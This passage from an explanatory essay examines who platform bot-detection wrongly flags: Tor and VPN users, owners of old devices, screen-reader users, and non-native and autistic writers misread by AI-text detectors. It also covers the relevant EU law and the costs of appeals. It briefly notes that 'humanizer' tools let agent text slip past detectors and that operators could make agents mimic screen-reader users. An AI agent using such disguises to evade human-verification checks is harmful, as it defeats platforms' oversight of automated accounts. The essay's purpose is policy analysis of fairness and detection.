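Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, and errors won't affect everyone equally. Suppose a small group of people scores one standard deviation lower than everyone else because of the browser they use. The original threshold would flag 15% of them, and the new one would flag 63%. Which people score lower depends on the evidence the platform collects.

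### Networks, browsers and old devices

Websites can recognise Tor users because the addresses from which Tor's traffic reaches the open web are public. *Do You See What I See?* (Khattak, Fifield and colleagues, 2016) found that 3.67% of the 1,000 most popular websites treated these users worse than other visitors, according to Benton's *Some web sites turning law-abiding Tor users into second-class citizens*. Some sites locked them out, while others demanded CAPTCHAs or limited what they could do. The researchers' summary, *“Do you see what I see?” ask Tor users* (Bentham's Gaze), compares this to censorship, except that the publisher does the blocking.

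The sites may have had good reason to be wary, since abusive visitors used the same addresses. But when a score is based on a shared address, including a VPN's, one visitor's conduct counts against everyone else who uses that address.

Turnstile is a Cloudflare check that visitors usually pass without solving a puzzle. In May 2026 it began looping endlessly for a developer whose browser hides details of the graphics hardware, according to hacktivis.me's *Cloudflare Turnstile requiring fingerprintable WebGL* (2026). Cloudflare explained on its test page that blocking fingerprinting makes a browser "look like a bot trying to hide its identity", and suggested temporarily allowing fingerprinting. The developer knew of no easy way to do that in this type of browser.

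On the Privacy Guides forum, in a thread also titled *Cloudflare Turnstile requiring fingerprintable WebGL*, one user reported that another privacy tool, Mullvad Browser, passed every Cloudflare check with its default settings. A second user replied that the Mullvad and Tor projects had already dealt with the problem. If so, the risk is greatest for people whose browser has few users and nobody to keep it compatible with each new check.

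Old devices cause similar trouble. Cole K (2026), in *So Reddit has decided that plain HTML is unsafe*, describes losing the use of a working eight-year-old phone and ten-year-old tablet because their operating systems were out of date. Cole K also blocks scripts and prefers Reddit's older, simpler design. In July 2026 Reddit began requiring a login for that design, which it called a significant source of scraping and automated traffic. The newer design stayed open to everyone. Scraping and automated traffic were also a key reason for the wider login plan Reddit announced in October, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026).

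People who share a device can look like one person running many accounts, as when 40 people log in on the same library computer. If a platform allows three accounts per phone, a family of five with one phone has to leave two people out. Someone without a phone can't receive a verification code unless they borrow a number, which may already be linked to another account.

### Disabled people and face checks

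CAPTCHAs are the biggest accessibility problem for people who use screen readers, software that reads web pages aloud, according to *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (2025) on the Luxembourg government site accessibilite.public.lu. That ranking comes from WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results* (2024), which had 1,539 respondents.

*Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft that the standards body W3C describes as work in progress, finds that each type of check excludes somebody. Blind people can't read distorted letters. Audio versions obscure the speech with noise, and in one early test of Hotmail's version, four people with good hearing all failed to understand it. Arithmetic puzzles are hard for people with dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers. Fingerprint readers fail for people without fingers and for some older people whose prints have worn down.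 Codes sent only by text message exclude people without a phone they can read, and codes sent only by voice call exclude deaf people.

Checks that run in the background avoid these problems unless their result is uncertain. The draft reports that Google's reCAPTCHA v2 often gave a traditional puzzle to people who navigated by keyboard, as many screen-reader users do. Sometimes it also withheld the audio version, with a message that their network might be sending automated queries. In *Accessibility barriers in reCAPTCHA v2*, WebdevUTRGV (2026) complained in April that site owners can't repair the widget's remaining barriers because of how Google embeds it in their pages.

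Making puzzles harder for AI systems may shut out more blind people, because some rely on AI to see the puzzles. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), 60% of 1,780 respondents said they commonly use AI to describe images, and 41% use it for guidance in online tasks.

Cloudflare has stopped issuing visual puzzles, which people abandon about 15% of the time, according to Wolters, Guerreiro and Martinetti in *Cloudflare is free of CAPTCHAs; Turnstile is free for everyone*. If the platform in the example gave such a puzzle to the 241,000 people it had wrongly flagged, about 36,000 would give up.

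*The most-seen UI on the Internet?* (2026) describes how Cloudflare then redesigned Turnstile to meet the strictest level of web accessibility standards. The redesign should help people who couldn't read or operate the widget, but not those whose browsers fail the test behind it. The endless loop began three months after Cloudflare announced the redesign. Cloudflare issues 7.6 billion challenges a day. If one in 10,000 wrongly stopped a person, there would be 760,000 such errors a day.

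Face checks can make more errors for some ethnic groups than for others. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms. Many were 10 to 100 times as likely to mistake one person for another in some groups, including West Africans, East Africans and East Asians, as in others. The rate at which they failed to recognise the same person varied much less between groups.

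False matches matter most to a platform that searches stored faces to stop people opening second accounts. Suppose it compares each newcomer with 1 million faces, and that a false match occurs once in 100 million comparisons for one group and once in 10 million for another. The platform would wrongly accuse about 1% of newcomers in the first group of already having an account, and almost 10% in the second. Algorithms have improved since 2019, and those tests didn't cover liveness checks, so a platform has to measure its own system's error rates.

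### Writers mistaken for machines

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) provides the best-known evidence of bias in text detectors. On average, the detectors tested wrongly classified 61% of essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, as AI-written, compared with 5% of essays by American eighth-graders.

The researchers then used ChatGPT to change the essays' vocabulary. Enriching the wording of the TOEFL essays lowered the error rate to 12%, and simplifying the American ones raised it to 57%. The non-native writers could therefore have avoided most of the false flags by using ChatGPT. Many detectors measure how easily a language model can predict each word, so they flag plain, conventional English. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) replied that there wasn't yet enough evidence to assert a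 bias, but found a bias plausible for the same reason.

Later tests show that the false-positive rate depends heavily on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. One detector flagged every manuscript, while another, Binoculars, flagged almost none. After human editors polished the manuscripts, one detector's false-positive rate rose from 20% to 27% and another's fell from 17% to 8%. (One of the researchers works for the company that did the editing.) Binoculars, however, barely beat guessing on single messages from real AI-driven bots, so a low false-positive rate is useful only if the detector also catches agents.

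The best commercial detectors now rarely flag text that people wrote unaided. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, while an open detector flagged 1,593. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also found that Pangram and GPTZero made very few errors on essays from before ChatGPT. But GPTZero's error rate rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted lower-confidence results and counted its "mixed" label as a sign of AI.

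These detectors often flag writing that a person has polished with AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. Neither flagged any of the originals, but after a language model revised the prose, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. When the researchers ran AI-written versions through a "humanizer", a program that disguises machine text, the detectors flagged fewer than 4%.

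A forum that relied on these detectors would therefore flag people who openly use AI to improve their English far more often than operators who disguise an agent's output. The revisions in the study went beyond grammar, so lighter editing might trigger fewer flags. The study also didn't examine multilingual writers separately. But if a forum only requires that a person decided what to post, these flags are false positives even when the detector correctly detects AI use.

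Autistic writers have complained of false accusations too. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from communities for autistic people and 1.5% from similar general communities. When they cut longer posts to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is small, the detector is outdated, and the researchers could only infer who was autistic from where people posted. Still, the results suggest that a detector with a low average error rate can have a higher one for a particular group.

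### Newcomers and hostile reports

A score based on account history puts every new user at a disadvantage, however ordinary their behaviour. In the opening example, an account started at odds of 19 to 1 of being human, and a data-centre connection had a likelihood ratio of 0.1. A newcomer whose VPN runs through a data centre therefore drops to 1.9 to 1, a 66% chance of being human. If a long-standing member's record has a likelihood ratio of 20, the same VPN leaves that member at 38 to 1, or 97%.

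Some people have good reasons for having a new account. They may have only just become old enough to join, or have left an abusive partner who knew their old account. Members who were wrongly removed also have to start again, without the record that would have protected them. W3C's draft supports limits on new accounts because new users rarely need full access immediately, but it advises sites to base those limits on studying what ordinary users do.

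Other people can also lower someone's score if the platform counts user reports as evidence, as Reddit does. According to PPC Land, some Reddit users feared that opponents would use reports to trigger checks on people with minority views. They were describing a risk rather than documented cases, but Huffman's announcement didn't detail any safeguards against it.

The danger is greatest if the platform treats each report as independent. Suppose readers report 2% of people's accounts and 20% of agents' accounts as bots, so a report has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. Two reports would lower an ordinary account's odds of being human from 19:1 to 0.19:1, a 16% chance, and two friends with a grudge could file both. The ratio may also be wrong for controversial speakers. If readers report 60% of the accounts that express an unpopular view, whether people or agents run them, a report against such an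 account is no evidence that it is a bot.

A platform can use reports only to decide which accounts to examine, and require other evidence before it imposes a check. It can also give less weight to people whose past reports were wrong. But both measures make the platform slower to act on warnings from alert readers, who may be the first to notice a new kind of agent.

### What European law requires

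The closest European judgment on probability scores is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. It concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The court had to decide whether SCHUFA made such a decision by producing a score, or whether only the lender did by acting on it.

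The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that calculating a credit score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Michalsons reports. The duties under Article 22 of the GDPR therefore fall on the scoring agency as well as the lender, according to Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. This was the court's first interpretation of the article, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out. The court sent the case back to Germany to settle whether a national exemption applied.

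A company that sells human-likelihood scores is much like SCHUFA when a site automatically refuses everyone below a certain score. But the judgment was about credit, and a court would first have to find that losing an account affects a person as seriously as being refused a loan. It could plausibly find this for someone who earns a living through the account, though this is doubtful for someone who only has to wait a day before commenting. Graded access may therefore carry less legal risk than outright refusal.

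The EU's Digital Services Act gives users more specific rights. A service that suspends an account or reduces the visibility of its posts for breaking the rules must normally explain why and say whether it used automation. Platforms, except those run by small businesses, must also accept complaints for at least six months and can't decide them by automated means alone. PPC Land reports that one Reddit user described losing her Instagram account after a false bot flag. She said she sent in videos of herself without success and found no way to reach a human reviewer. An EU user in her position would have a right to a human reviewer. The law probably helps newcomers less, because a platform that limits every new account isn't accusing anyone of breaking a rule.

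In March 2023, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined the scooter-rental company Cityscoot €125,000, partly because its app used Google's reCAPTCHA to collect information from customers' phones without properly informing them or getting their consent. The fine also covered excessive location tracking, so only part of the amount was for the reCAPTCHA breach. If a platform needs consent to collect such evidence of being human, it also needs another check for people who refuse, and an agent's operator can refuse too.

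### What it costs to shut out fewer people

Defenders of graded access reply that a platform can reduce the harm to people without giving up its scores, for example by offering several routes to the same tier. W3C's draft recommends a choice of unrelated checks and notes that European public-sector purchasing standards don't accept reliance on a single biometric.

In the tiered policy described earlier, 18,000 people and 17,500 agents had to take a step-up check, which 90% of the people and 20% of the agents passed. Suppose those who fail can try a different check, which 80% of the people and 30% of the agents pass. The number of people still restricted falls from 1,800 to 360, but 7,700 agents get through instead of 3,500. The second check admits about three extra agents for each extra person, so it is worthwhile if shutting out a person is more than about three times as bad as admitting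 an agent.

The platform could try to keep agents out of the second route by making it difficult to use repeatedly, for example by having a local library confirm that it has met the person. The route would be open to everyone, which is better than reserving it for people who register as disabled. W3C's draft says that disabled people and their organisations usually oppose such registers strongly, because of the loss of privacy and the stigma. The library check would take up staff time, and an operator could still pay people to go.

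Restricting an account instead of banning it makes each error less harmful, but moderators then have to review what restricted accounts submit. If every flagged account submits one post a day and each post takes 20 seconds to review, the platform needs 46 reviewers on eight-hour shifts with the original detector. After imitation improves and the platform restores 95% detection, it needs 200 reviewers. Agents can submit far more than one post a day, so the platform also has to limit submissions, including those from people it has wrongly flagged.

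Appeals to human reviewers can correct errors that no second check would catch. Karr and colleagues recommend that anyone judging a flagged text also look at its drafts and revision history and ask the author to explain the work. But forum members rarely have drafts of a comment, and an agent can invent an explanation. If all 289,000 flagged accounts in the example appealed and each case took five minutes, reviewers would need 24,000 hours. If they wrongly restored one in five of the flagged agents, the share of agents caught would fall from 95% to 76%.

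Publishing error rates by group would let outsiders see who is wrongly shut out most often. The Digital Services Act already requires many services to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break these down by language. The Act doesn't require figures for disabled people or users of privacy tools, and platforms usually don't know which users belong to these groups. A platform could instead test its detector on volunteers from each group. About 750 volunteers per group would be enough to measure an error rate of around 2% to within one percentage point.

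Published figures may also help operators pass their agents off as human. If the figures show that the platform is lenient with screen-reader users, an operator can make agents behave like screen-reader users. The platform can publish the error rates and keep the individual signals secret, but operators can still discover some of those signals by trial and error.
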